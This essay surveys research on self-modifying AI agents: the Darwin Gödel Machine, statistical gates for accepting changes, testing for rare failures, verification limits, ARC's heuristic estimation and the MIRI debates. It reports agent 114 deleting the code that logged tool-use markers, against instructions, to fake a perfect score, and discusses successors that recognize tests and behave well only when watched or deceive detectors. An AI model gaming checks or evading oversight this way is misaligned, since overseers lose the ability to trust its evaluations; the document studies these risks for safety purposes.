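Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only when it has a proof that the rewrite is useful, while the Darwin Gödel Machine uses benchmark results instead of a proof. Each of its agents is a Python program built around a language model. An agent can edit its own prompts, tools and workflow, but it cannot change the language model or the procedure that selects agents.

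Zhang and colleagues started with one simple agent that could run commands and view or overwrite whole files. They then ran 80 rounds of the following procedure:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few working offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code.
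3. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a larger set.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents learned, for example, to edit parts of files and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

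These gains carried over to another model and another benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer language model, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench also solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, twice as many as the original agent did.

The archive mattered too. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have ended this lineage before it produced that agent. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always modified the latest agent, one poor change made later progress harder.

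Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a better coding score is also better at improving itself, since self-modification is a coding task. Wang and colleagues found that the score can be a poor guide to this potential, which counts against the assumption. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine instead guides the search with a measure of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and its descendants, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). This measure takes account of later consequences that a benchmark score leaves out, but it requires building and testing descendants.

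### A perfect score without a solution

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in the language model. When its input was very long, the model sometimes made up a test run with passing results.

To measure this, the researchers had the agent's code put markers in the log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using one. Each agent attempted three tasks and could score up to 2 points.

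Agent 96 scored 1.67 by detecting and removing some of the imaginary output. Agent 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, but it did so by deleting the code that logged the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The check could then no longer detect imaginary output. A rule that kept the highest-scoring agent would have chosen agent 114, even though it had not solved the problem.

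The agents could not see the checking code while they modified themselves. When Zhang and colleagues left it visible, the agents gamed the check this way more often. Hiding a test's code therefore seems to help, but it did not stop agent 114.

### Keeping only real improvements

Even without gaming, scores are noisy. Suppose two agents each solve half of all problems, and we test each separately on 40 problems. The newer one will score higher about 46% of the time, so a system that keeps whatever scores higher will accept many useless changes.

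*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured this with small language models that solved school mathematics problems while another model suggested changes to their prompts. When no real gain was available, the usual rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, at least 72% of which were not improvements. The most fragile agent lost 4.9 percentage points. The author, a pseudonymous independent researcher, tested only small models and prompt changes, so the rates may differ elsewhere, but the statistical problem is general.

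ZayxShawn's remedy is a betting game. Both agents attempt the same problems, and the game counts only those that exactly one of them solves. The system starts with $1 and bets half its current money on the new agent each time. Its money grows by half if the new agent solved the problem and halves if the old one did. The system accepts the new agent once the money reaches $20, which takes eight wins in a row or a longer sequence that includes some losses. If the new agent is no better, the bets are at best fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. Steinhardt's proposal for limiting the drift of an agent's goals uses the same fact about martingales.

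A 5% risk per candidate can still produce many mistakes over a long run. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the risk for the whole run. With a total allowance of 5%, the kth candidate gets 5%/(k(k + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. These allowances never add up to more than 5%, so the chance that the system ever accepts a change that is not an improvement is at most 5%, however many candidates it tests.

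They tried this on a program for numerical integration, with 2,000 runs of 40 proposals each. A rule that accepted any setting that did better on eight sampled tasks made at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of the runs. The new method made none, and its final settings solved 77.7% of the tasks instead of 75.8%, but it needed about nine times as many comparisons. A plain 5% test for each candidate also made no false acceptances and needed slightly fewer comparisons, so this experiment does not show that the limit for the whole run was necessary.

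The shrinking allowances also make later improvements harder to accept. In the betting game, $1 would have to grow to $2,200 before the tenth candidate was accepted. In one calculation by Wu and colleagues, a test detected a modest improvement 29% of the time with a 5% allowance, but only 4.6% of the time with the tenth candidate's allowance. With that smaller allowance, no test limited to the same 512 observations could have detected the improvement more than 14.6% of the time.

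They prove a related limit on very long runs. Suppose the evidence about any one candidate is at most 10,000 times as likely if the candidate is a real improvement as if it is useless. A real improvement then passes with probability at most 10,000 times its allowance. Since the allowances add up to 5%, the system accepts at most 500 candidates on average, even if it runs forever. To make Fallenstein's billions of rewrites, an agent would need much stronger evidence about each rewrite, or a way to share evidence between them.

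### The part that must stay fixed

The guarantee requires that no modification can change the evaluator, the test data, the decision code or the record of how much of the allowance the system has used. Wu and colleagues state that a change to any of these needs a separate argument. An agent that can also rewrite its method for approving successors therefore still needs some reason to trust the new method. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that later systems such as Hyperagents already let agents edit their own self-modification procedure, so designers cannot assume that these parts will stay fixed.

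Within such a boundary, an agent's average score can rise even if it does worse on tasks it used to do well. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore count every change on those tasks as a possible loss. Suppose an agent fails 20% of its tasks. A modification improves its results on the failed tasks enough to add 5 percentage points to the overall score, and changes its results on the other 80% by at most 5 points on average. Those changes can lower the overall score by at most 0.8 × 5 = 4 points, so the score still rises by at least 1 point.

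This rule stops working as the agent gets better. If the agent fails only 4% of its tasks, a modification can add at most 4 points, but the possible loss is 0.96 × 5 = 4.8 points, so no modification can pass. Designers can lower the permitted change, but they then need more tests to confirm that a modification stays within it.

In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) combined statistical gates with several other mechanisms in a working coding agent. On 52 SWE-bench tasks, the full combination raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another. The gates can only choose among behaviours that the fixed language model already produces, so the other mechanisms had to supply better options.

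### How much a clean record can show

All these methods compare average scores, and a successor with a better average may still fail disastrously on rare occasions. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not limit such losses.

We can estimate the risk of rare failures by counting them. Suppose a successor fails each trial with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this is below 5%, observing no failures rules out that value of p with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

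| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3 billion |
| 1 in 100 billion | about 300 billion |

The last row shows the rate Fallenstein wanted for each rewrite. At one trial per second, three billion trials would take 95 years on one machine, or about five weeks on a thousand machines. This may be practical for short tasks in a simulation, but not if each trial has to follow a successor for months.

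These are failure rates per trial, so a successor that will make many decisions needs a much stricter bound. If it will make a million decisions and any failure would be a disaster, keeping the total risk below 1% requires a failure rate of 1 in 100 million. Showing this would take about 300 million trials without a failure. A single failure during testing raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the testers then fix the fault, they have a new program, and strictly they have to restart the count of trials. The same applies to every self-modification, unless someone can show that the change does not affect the behaviour under test.

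### When the tests differ from real use

The calculation assumes that the trials resemble the situations in which the successor will work. Suppose it always fails when it loses its network connection, and this happens in 1 of 10,000 tests. It has a 74% chance of passing all of 3,000 tests. If it then moves to a place where the connection is down 10% of the time, it will fail in 10% of cases, a hundred times the rate the tests seemed to rule out.

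Designers can allow for changed conditions if they can put an upper limit on the change. One measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two sets of conditions give to any event. A successor's failure rate can rise by at most this distance. If the distance is 1%, then 3,000 trials without a failure support a failure rate of at most about 1.1% instead of 0.1%. Cai and colleagues similarly reduce their guaranteed gains to allow for changes in users' tasks. But when the target failure rate is one in a billion, even a small distance can exceed it, and nobody can measure the distance to conditions that have not yet arisen.

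A successor that can tell when it is being tested causes a worse problem. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it has harmful goals and behaves well only in tests. If it recognizes every test, it will pass them all just as a safe successor would, so passing more tests does not lower the chance that it is harmful below 1%.

Tests are still useful if the successor sometimes mistakes them for real use. If it makes this mistake in 1 test in 1,000 and then misbehaves, 3,000 tests have a 95% chance of exposing it. Making tests hard to distinguish from real use can therefore matter more than running many of them.

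### Verification with a time limit

Moser and colleagues' basic result showed that, even without noise, no automatic verifier can always finish and accept exactly the real improvements. They also prove that no program can always do the easier task of finding one improvement on a list of proposals, even if it can read the code that generates the list. For any such search program, they construct a list on which every proposal but one is the current program, which outputs 0. The remaining proposal runs the search program, and outputs 0 if the search program chooses it and 1 otherwise. This proposal is the only possible improvement on the list, but it is an improvement only when the search program does not choose it.

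Hiding the verifier's code makes such a candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists. The record of accepted and rejected proposals may also help an agent learn to predict the verifier.

Verification becomes possible if designers limit the running time and the number of proposals. The verifier can then run every proposal up to the time limit and choose one with a better score. The troublesome candidate now fails because it would have to run the whole verifier, which takes longer than the candidate's time limit.

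The guarantee covers only what happens within that limit, and repeated updates can make this gap worse. Moser and colleagues describe a series of programs in which each update makes one task faster but loses the ability to do another. With ten tasks, the series goes as follows:

| Updates so far | Tasks solved within the limit | Tasks solved later | All tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
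| 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The verifier correctly detects an improvement at every step, while the number of tasks the program can solve falls by half. None of the programs refers to itself or tries to deceive the verifier. A statistical gate with the same time limit would accept these updates too, since the improvement in the measured score is real. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional tests with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss if the limit were long enough. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the agent adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

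These theorems leave open whether real systems can improve themselves and whether useful verifiers exist. The impossibility results apply to verifiers that must be right about every possible program, and rejecting some improvements is often acceptable for the sake of safety. The drift result shows that the true score can fall, not that it usually will. The theorems also do not cover a verifier that consults people, because a person is not a fixed program that always finishes. Human oversight therefore remains an option, but the theorems do not show that people would judge successors any better.

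### Estimates that assume independence until corrected

Heuristic estimation uses the structure of a program to estimate what the program will do, without proving the answer or relying on a sample of runs. It is therefore a form of reasoning under logical uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out the approach in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). The estimator starts by treating events as independent and revises its estimate when it finds a connection between them.

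Suppose a boiler explodes only if its pressure sensor and its safety valve fail on the same day. The sensor fails on 1% of days and the valve on 2%. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail on a given day is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02%. We then learn that both parts use the same power supply, which fails on 0.5% of days and always disables both. On the remaining days, the sensor fails about 0.5% of the time and the valve about 1.5%. The corrected estimate is 0.5% for the power supply plus about 0.008% for separate failures, or roughly 0.51%, which is about 25 times the first estimate. This heuristic estimate uses only the connections found so far and can be revised if we find another, whereas a proof would have to rule out every other connection between the parts.

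When the conditions for a failure are independent, estimating each one separately can take far fewer tests than looking for the failure itself. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* considers a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe's probability is therefore 1 in 10¹⁸, and finding it by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million runs, and multiplying the results gives an estimate of the catastrophe's probability.

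ARC also describes a circuit with 100 input bits. By a simple argument, it should output 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Detecting the difference by random testing takes about 10,000 runs. If an estimator is given an explanation showing that only the first ten bits affect the output, it can run the circuit on all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer.

ARC conjectures that something similar is possible for every neural network. Its matching sampling principle is, roughly, that every network has an explanation not much longer than its own description, and that an estimator given this explanation can predict the network's average output at least as accurately as random testing can in the same time. People do not need to understand the explanation, because a program will read it. ARC requires the estimator to do well on randomly chosen questions about the network,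 so that the explanation cannot just contain the answer.

The estimator must also reason from structure instead of assuming that the cases it has checked represent the rest. Suppose an argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, and the estimator then finds an output of 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Without an explanation for these outputs, it counts them but still assumes an average of 0 for the other inputs, whereas random testing would estimate an average of 1. ARC's estimator seems to give the hundred results too little weight, but it would not infer good behaviour everywhere from good behaviour in tests.

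### Results on neural networks

The Alignment Research Center reported in 2025 that it had methods that match random testing on several mathematical problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. It had earlier studied rare outputs of more realistic models. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on that work, methods that used a model's internals did better than plain random testing, but the team then moved to simpler networks with random weights.

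*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents ARC's clearest result so far on such networks. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a basic neural network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and applies a simple function to the results. The researchers estimated an MLP's average output over random inputs without running it on any of them.

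Their method summarises the possible values in each layer with numbers called cumulants. The first cumulants are the averages, and the second describe how much the values vary and how they vary together. Higher cumulants measure departures from the bell-shaped normal distribution. The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates those of each layer in turn. Tracking more cumulants takes longer but gives a better estimate.

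For a network with n units in each layer, random testing takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. The best new method takes time proportional to n/ε², so it is faster by a factor of n, ignoring constants. The theorem applies to sufficiently wide networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, and only when ε is small. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 units and a more common activation function, the method did better than random testing over a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the events became rarer, and random testing is weakest on rare events.

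These networks had random weights and no training. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction whose eventual goal is to cover all trained networks. Training may create structure that makes estimates much easier, but someone also has to find an explanation of that structure. ARC conjectures that this need not take much longer than the training. If so, finding the explanation would roughly double the time needed to build a successor.

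Such an estimate would be especially useful for a successor that can recognize tests, because it doesn't require running the successor. But the estimator needs an exact description of the inputs and of what counts as a failure. Such a description is possible for board games or simulated machines, and much harder for a successor that will act in the open world. ARC suggests using another AI system to detect catastrophic outputs, but acknowledges that a smarter successor might deceive the detector.

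The theorem also limits only the average error over many random networks, not the error for a particular successor. If the explanation of a successor omits a shared cause, like the power supply in the boiler, the estimated risk can be far too low.

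## Whether the theory must come before self-modifying systems

Testing leaves designers with doubts about a successor, but they may not need a theory of how agents reason about successors before they build a system that can modify itself. They could develop the theory while building the system, or leave it to the first capable AI system.

Soares and Fallenstein concede that application has often come before theory, and that work begun this early may turn out to be irrelevant. They also accept that early smarter-than-human systems could do much of the research, provided people could trust the results. But they want people to work out in advance whatever is needed to build a minimal system that deserves this trust. The dispute is mostly about whether that requires a theory of reasoning about successors.

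### What people cannot hand over

Soares and Fallenstein argue that no AI research can be safely delegated to a highly intelligent agent with an incentive to deceive its programmers, including research on how to remove that incentive. By contrast, a capable automated engineer that started with poor vision could still improve computer vision, and most agents have reason to want better vision whatever their goals are.

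Delegation can also fail because nobody can state the task, as in Soares and Fallenstein's example of revising one's confidence without a theory of probability. Without the theory, people also have no exact answers on small problems against which to check a machine's approximations, even if the machine is perfectly honest.

Soares and Fallenstein's main historical example is chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play it, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, but no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to draw every possible continuation as a branch of a tree, mark each final position as won, lost or drawn, and work backwards to the present move. No computer can do this for the whole game. With about 30 legal moves in each position, five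 moves by each side already give about 600 trillion sequences. But the tree shows what a practical program approximates when it searches a few moves ahead and guesses the rest, and Soares and Fallenstein think it would be hard to justify confidence in such guesses without the ideal solution.

They want a similar account of general intelligence. They say that to be confident in a system, one needs to know exactly what problem it should solve and why this particular system will solve it. The second question can't be answered until the system exists, but people can work on the first now.

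A reviewer quoted in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) thought that studying a real system would easily yield stronger results. The reviewer's example was AlphaGo, a Go program that estimates its chance of winning from each position. If it rates one position as a win, it should also rate as a win any position from which it can move to that one. This requirement resembles coherence between logical sentences, and the reviewer expected AlphaGo to come closer to meeting it with more search and training. The example also supports Soares and Fallenstein, because the requirement is easy to state only for someone who already thinks of a game as a tree, and nobody has an equally clear description of when to trust a smarter successor.

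### Christiano's case for delegation

In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Paul Christiano argues that self-improvement needs no special theory because it "would be handled correctly by a human-level reasoner as a special case". He imagines an agent that shares our values and estimates every empirical or mathematical quantity as well as we do. The value of a future that contains a particular successor is one such quantity. The agent will not predictably overestimate or underestimate this value, so the agent will give the successor the right weight in its plans. Christiano concludes that researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, and that if they don't, they can probably delegate it to a human-level AI.

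This argument resembles the one about perfect reasoners, but it requires only that the agent be as good as people. That makes the premise more realistic and the conclusion weaker. If people are poor judges of successors, an agent that matches them will be too, but it will do no worse than human designers facing the same decision. That is enough for Christiano, who is asking where safety researchers should spend their time and would rather they worked on other parts of the problem.

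The premise also covers *every* quantity, including the value of successors, so designers who have tested an agent mainly on other questions don't know whether it satisfies the premise. Soares and Fallenstein's appeal to human fallibility applies here. Christiano's argument doesn't answer it, because he shows what follows if the agent is good at all such estimates, and they want to find out whether it is.

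Christiano accepts that an agent might need so much confidence in each change that it falls behind less careful competitors. But he thinks a human-level AI could also do the work of raising that confidence, and he doubts that people would save much time by starting early. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply efficiency by more than 13 (1.3¹⁰), and by then the improved system can do far better design work than the people who prepared for it. He therefore considers talk of billions of changes misleading and thinks "tens" would be more accurate.

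Deploying changes in batches also wouldn't slow a team down much. If the team waits to deploy until it has a 30% improvement, it works at no less than 1/1.3, or 77%, of the speed it could have had. With only ten batches, the team also needs far less confidence in each one than it would in each of the billions of rewrites that Fallenstein imagined. On Christiano's view, the later systems are responsible for making later changes safe. This works only if the first ten batches preserve the values and judgment those systems need to do that.

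He worries most about a fault that conceals itself, where a program behaves almost exactly as its designers intended but pursues something slightly different. He expects such faults to be rarer than ordinary bugs. Older systems could watch their successors, and an unexpected situation is unlikely to defeat several supervisory systems at once. He adds that bugs are most dangerous when an adversary searches for them, and that AI design generally has no adversary. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiment counts against this point. Its search for high scores produced an agent that deleted the markers its evaluators relied on, although nobody was trying to defeat the evaluation.

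Christiano also considers the objection that an AI might pass on its designers' mistakes about reasoning. If the designers leave out a valid pattern of inference, the first AI would regard that pattern as an error and design successors that reject it too. He replies that an effective reasoner will adopt any pattern that leads to accurate predictions, much as people have revised their rules of logic over time. This is a good answer for patterns that experience tests often, but a weaker one for approving successors, where the cases are few and the results arrive late. It also doesn't cover an agent's rule for comparing actions it never takes, since no observation shows what those actions would have led to.

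*Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, a reply to a forum version of Christiano's argument, accepts much of it. Its author had moved significantly towards a plan in which people build an agent with human-level ability in mathematical philosophy. The agent improves itself some tens of times, until it is perhaps 10 or 100 times as capable as a human, and then invents and approves a decision-making framework reliable enough for much faster self-improvement. The author had at first thought that even the initial agent was probably too difficult to create. Under this plan, the theory still comes before the most dangerous self-modifications, but a machine develops it, and people have to trust a small number of earlier modifications without it.

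A capable agent may also have its own reasons for caution. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that the reasons for humans to fear more capable AI also apply to an AI considering whether to improve itself, so he expects AIs that could self-improve to avoid it. He grants that some might fail to recognize the danger, and that others might solve the alignment problem and improve themselves without risk. But an AI that solves the problem for itself only ensures that its successor will share the original AI's goals. If those goals are harmful to people, the AI's caution only delays the harm.

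### The 2016 reviews and Soares's replies

Open Philanthropy's reviewers disagreed about the quality of MIRI's papers, but most of its own advisers doubted the papers' relevance. An external reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's work on HOL thought only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer also warned that the method might fail at scale in ways that were hard to predict.

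One internal reviewer agreed with Christiano and expected self-reference to cause no serious trouble for probabilistic reasoners that judge their own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use. The reviewer also thought developers would probably train systems to reason well and find out from experience how reliable they were. Even so, the reviewer believed that anyone who found the case clear-cut had probably not engaged seriously with MIRI's argument.

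Soares agreed with most of this review, including the prediction that developers would probably lack a principled understanding of early systems. But he thought that aligning a smarter-than-human system without such an understanding would be much harder than the review suggested, and that using basic research to influence which kind of system people build first would be easier. Neither belief is about Löb's theorem, so a proof that the obstacle disappears for probabilistic agents would not have settled the dispute.

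Another internal reviewer expected real agents to rely on heuristics and to use logic only when it helped. Soares replied that heuristics approximate something, and that they probably won't work well if the thing they approximate wouldn't work. This is a reason to study the ideal, but it assumes that a useful heuristic has an identifiable ideal behind it, which may not be true in trained systems.

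The reviewers' objection to results about the limit of unlimited computation was harder to answer. One pointed out that a decision-maker who has to act early cannot tell how close the current estimate is to its final value. Another thought it was close to self-defeating for a theory about the lack of computing power to allow unlimited computing power. Soares answered that earlier ideals of inductive reasoning were uncomputable, so even a hopelessly slow algorithm was progress. He added that attempts to combine the methods of the two papers on logical uncertainty had led to logical induction. Logical induction is a much stronger result, but it has the same weakness for a parent that must choose on a particular day.

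One reviewer suggested double Q-learning as a more practical model for this kind of research. Q-learning, a standard method for training agents, tends to overestimate the value of situations because it takes the highest of several noisy estimates. Suppose two actions are each worth 0, and each estimate is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is 1 in three cases out of four, so it averages 0.5. Double Q-learning corrects this by choosing an action with one set of estimates and evaluating it with another, so the chosen action's estimated value averages 0, its true value.

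A parent that picks the most promising of many successors risks the same overestimate, so this work bears directly on self-modification. Soares agreed that it was a good place to focus, but he expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help and preferred problems they were unlikely to take up.

A reviewer also speculated that MIRI studied bounded rationality because self-modifying agents would eventually change themselves to fit the correct theory of it. Soares found this plausible but was more concerned that advanced systems will have reasons to correct their own irrationalities, so any safety measure that depends on one may not last. This is a reason to understand good reasoning early, even if a system can work out the theory itself, because its designers need to know which of its features it will have reason to remove.

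### Dewey's estimate

MIRI calls its work on logical uncertainty, decision theory and reasoning about successors "highly reliable agent design". *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) describes it as one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, tried to quantify its prospects.

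Dewey agreed that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe if people did not understand what they were building. But he gave only about a 20% chance that this research, once mature, would significantly help people build aligned systems, even if people did little other alignment research. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real system. The research also had fewer supporters among AI researchers than he would expect if it were very promising.

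His estimate fell to about 10% once he considered alternatives, especially training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people endorsed. He thought this approach would also cope better with unforeseen problems, because it does not rely on researchers to find and formally solve every important problem in advance. He acknowledged that parts of MIRI's work, such as logical uncertainty, might prove necessary for it. He still wanted some of MIRI's research to continue, partly because few others would do it.

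Soares replied that small early choices can be very hard to undo. His example was the programming language C, whose designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programs that mishandle the end of the text have been a major source of security flaws ever since. The example shows that a basic design choice can do lasting harm, but C's designers did not lack a theory of text, so better foundations would have helped only if someone had used them to foresee the problem.

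Dewey and Soares were closer on what happens when a design is seriously flawed. Dewey expected at least some informative failures to occur early. Soares also thought a serious flaw would most likely produce a system that did not work or, next most likely, one so visibly misaligned that its developers would know not to use it. He feared that the developers might then be unable to find a solution in a reasonable time. So for him, too, the theory is valuable largely because it saves time when time may be short. Dewey accepted that some failures would stay hidden until a system was very capable.

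### Keeping the top level fixed

After leaving MIRI, Demski looked for collaborators on tiling, and a commenter on his project suggested an easier goal. Researchers could assume that the top level of the learning algorithm never changes, while the system it trains becomes very powerful. The system could still improve itself in some ways, but researchers would not need to show that the top level survives self-modification. The Darwin Gödel Machine already works this way, since its agents cannot change the language model or the selection procedure.

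Demski objected that people do not know what algorithms a powerful learning system will develop inside itself, so they cannot rule out agents with their own views about self-improvement. He also thought that knowing what the system would converge to was not enough, because convergence would take too long in any interesting case. The commenter replied that a good guarantee for the whole system would have to show that no such agent could escape its limits. The commenter is right, but proving that no agent could escape may be as hard as the problem the fixed level was meant to avoid.

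The proposal reduces what the theory has to cover. It is compatible with the tiling research, which the commenter wanted several people to continue. Demski has given up on the approach based on Löb's theorem and now prefers probabilistic results about a system's overall safety properties to proofs that every action is safe.

### Where the research stands

MIRI no longer has a team for this work. MIRI (2024) praised its Agent Foundations researchers' work but announced that it was parting ways with them. Its leadership had considered giving the team a new focus or making it an independent group fiscally sponsored by MIRI. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI said policy and communications would probably be a higher priority than research.

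Later that year, a member of MIRI's communications staff told Roko, an Effective Altruism Forum user, that the organization had a new Technical Governance Team and was doing some alignment research, "though much less than before". In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee defended the former team as an excellent investment at the time, but stressed that this was a personal opinion.

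Very few people are developing the theory that Soares and Fallenstein wanted to come first. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) reported that he had been without a job for just over a month and had not yet found funding, but was returning to his research. When he advertised his tiling project, he knew of nobody else from the earlier work who was still pursuing it. He has since published further results with new collaborators.

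AI companies have begun to use AI systems to build the next ones. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate.

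OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct this work and set the priorities. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both companies reported their own figures, and neither describes a system that decides on its own authority to replace itself. But their reports show people delegating parts of AI design before anyone has a mature theory of when to trust a successor.

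### Can AI systems develop the theory?

If Christiano is right, AI systems should eventually be able to help develop the theory. But in the discussion of his project, Demski called the models of the time "worse-than-useless" for this kind of research because they produced good-looking answers at the expense of correctness. A convincing but false proof can waste more of a researcher's time than having no proof.

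More recent evidence makes this objection much weaker for theorems that a computer can check. AI agents wrote Lean-checked mathematics for Duclaux and colleagues, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) presented 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs could contain errors, so Demski's concern still applies to those.

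People can now delegate the proof of a precisely stated tiling theorem without trusting the system that finds it, because Lean can check the proof. Lean cannot check whether the theorem's definitions capture what people mean by trust. Demski says that new tiling results require new concepts as well as proofs, and that finding those concepts takes philosophical skill. This supports the argument from Bayesian inference and chess.

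### Evidence that could shift the dispute

Forecasts about self-modification would test Christiano's premise most directly. Suppose that when a system is 95% sure of a claim about an ordinary program, it is right 95% of the time. Researchers could then collect 200 cases in which it is 95% sure that a particular change to its own training will leave some behaviour intact, and make each change in a copy. If its calibration carried over, about 10 of these forecasts should fail. If 30 failed, chance would be a very poor explanation. The system's general record would then be a bad guide to its judgment of successors, which would favour a separate check.

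About 10 failures would support Christiano's view, but only for changes like those in the test. Researchers would also need to check separately the changes the system rated highest, because the top-rated options are more likely to be overestimated. *Research agenda supervising AIs improving AIs* proposes some of the necessary tools, including benchmarks that test whether a language model can modify itself stably through self-training and methods for tracking how its behaviour drifts.

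Researchers could also plant a harmless flaw in a system's standard for approving changes, then let the system design several generations of successors in a closed environment. If later generations found and removed the flaw without help, that would support Christiano's claim that effective reasoners correct their own standards, whereas if each generation approved the flaw because it had inherited the flawed standard, that would support settling those standards before building self-modifying systems.

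Dewey said he would change his mind if a complete axiomatic description helped to predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. One example would be a tiling condition that correctly predicted, in experiments, which agents would remove a safety constraint. If developers instead keep finding and fixing such failures early without the theory, his low estimate will look justified, at least for failures that appear before a system is powerful enough to hide them.
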